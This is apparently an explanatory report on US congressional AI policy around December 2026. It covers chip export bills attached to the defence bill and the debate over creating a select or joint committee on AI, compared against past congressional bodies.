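The first new AI law could pass before the new Congress begins. On 3 December Tim Scott, the Republican chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, agreed to add three bills on exports of chips and chipmaking equipment to this year's defence bill. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that he was the last lawmaker whose approval they needed. These are the bills that Amodei supports. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for half a century, so they now have a very good chance of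 becoming law.

Scott gave his approval shortly before he opened a televised hearing at which senators questioned Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, about chips reaching China. Members had already worked on the bills for months, so Huang's testimony did not produce the agreement, though the scandal that led to the hearing probably helped. A year earlier Nvidia and the White House had persuaded negotiators to remove a similar measure from the defence bill, but this year the company had far fewer allies.

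The House version of the defence bill would also create a programme for reporting AI incidents within the Defense Department, according to MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate*. Negotiators had not released the final text by early December, so it was unclear whether the programme had survived.

The chip bills would not require an American developer to test a model or report an accident.

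#### Would a special committee help?

A chamber of Congress can create a select committee for a particular subject, often for a limited time. On 9 September 2026, Ruben Gallego asked Senate leaders to create one on AI, and Ben Ray Luján, a New Mexico Democrat, did the same two weeks later. Luján argued that AI "does not fit neatly within a single policy lane" (Keith, 2026, *Luján Calls for Bipartisan Senate Select Committee on AI*). His proposed committee would hold hearings, recommend policies and coordinate the work of existing committees without replacing them.

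In the House, Ted Lieu of California and Bill Foster of Illinois met Hakeem Jeffries, who is set to become Speaker, to discuss a similar committee, Hindustan Times reported. In *A Congressional Joint Select Committee on AI Is the Best Chance*, the Center for American Progress, a think tank close to the Democrats, argues instead for a joint committee of both chambers that would concentrate on automated AI research.

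Such a committee could hire technical staff and keep them on the subject for two years. It could question the same company about testing, security and jobs, regardless of which committee normally handles each topic. It could hold long closed sessions on classified evidence, then publish what it safely could. A joint committee would also produce one set of findings for both chambers, although both would have to agree to create the committee.

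Whether any of this led to law would depend largely on the committee's powers. Past special bodies have varied a great deal.

| Body | Could it send a bill to the floor? | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, 1946–77 | Yes | It dominated nuclear legislation for three decades |
| House Select Committee on Homeland Security, 2002 | Yes | It assembled the bill that created the Department of Homeland Security, which became law in five months |
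| Joint Select Committee on Deficit Reduction, 2011 | Yes, with a guaranteed vote | Its 12 members could not agree, so there was no bill |
| Schumer's AI group, 2023–24 | No | A roadmap that Congress mostly ignored |
| House AI task force, 2024 | No | A report and no major law |

The AI bodies fell short partly because they could only advise. Afterwards, members had to start again in standing committees whose chairs had their own priorities. The AI bodies also sought agreement between the parties, which favoured recommendations vague enough for everyone to accept. But the deficit committee had all the power it needed and still failed, so formal authority is not enough unless members are willing to compromise.

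The atomic committee is also an awkward model because, according to critics, it became a promoter of the industry it was supposed to watch. Its members knew more about nuclear technology than the rest of Congress, and for years it faced little competition from other committees. An AI committee that relied on companies for its information could also end up promoting their industry.

The strongest resistance comes from inside Congress. Some incoming chairs are lobbying against a House select committee to protect their own jurisdictions, according to Lau and colleagues. They have a reasonable point, since a new committee could delay bills that existing committees are ready to move. But some members like the idea because it would spare their own staff from studying AI in depth. A senior Democrat told Axios that it would be "a waste" to have staff do so when a special committee could "do that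 work for me" (Solender (2026), in *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings*). This is worrying because every member would still have to vote on the committee's bill, and a member whose staff knew nothing about AI would have to rely on someone else's judgment.

House Democrats have already tried a weaker alternative, a party commission on AI that Jeffries set up in December 2025. Rep. Zoe Lofgren's office (2025) said it would develop expertise with companies and the relevant committees. Truthout reports that the commission's five members received unusually large support from political groups, executives and investors linked to AI. Donations do not prove that anyone changed a policy. But outsiders have little reason to trust a party commission's conclusions, because it need not include critics of the industry or members of the other party.

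A new House group, the AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, has members from both parties. Its founders, including Nathaniel Moran, want it to assess AI incidents quickly and tell Congress what caused them. A caucus is voluntary and has no subpoena power, so if a company refused to hand over its logs, the caucus would have to ask a committee to demand them.

The House can create a select committee by a simple majority vote, including through the rules it adopts when the new Congress meets on 3 January 2027. Jeffries had not ruled one out by October. In the Senate, Schumer won re-election as Democratic leader on 1 December against Chris Van Hollen, who had backed a joint committee. Schumer has not said whether he wants one. If the leaders create a committee, the resolution creating it should say whether it can issue subpoenas and send its own bill to the floor. If the committee cannot send a bill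 to the floor, the resolution could at least require the standing committees to vote on its recommendations by a fixed date.
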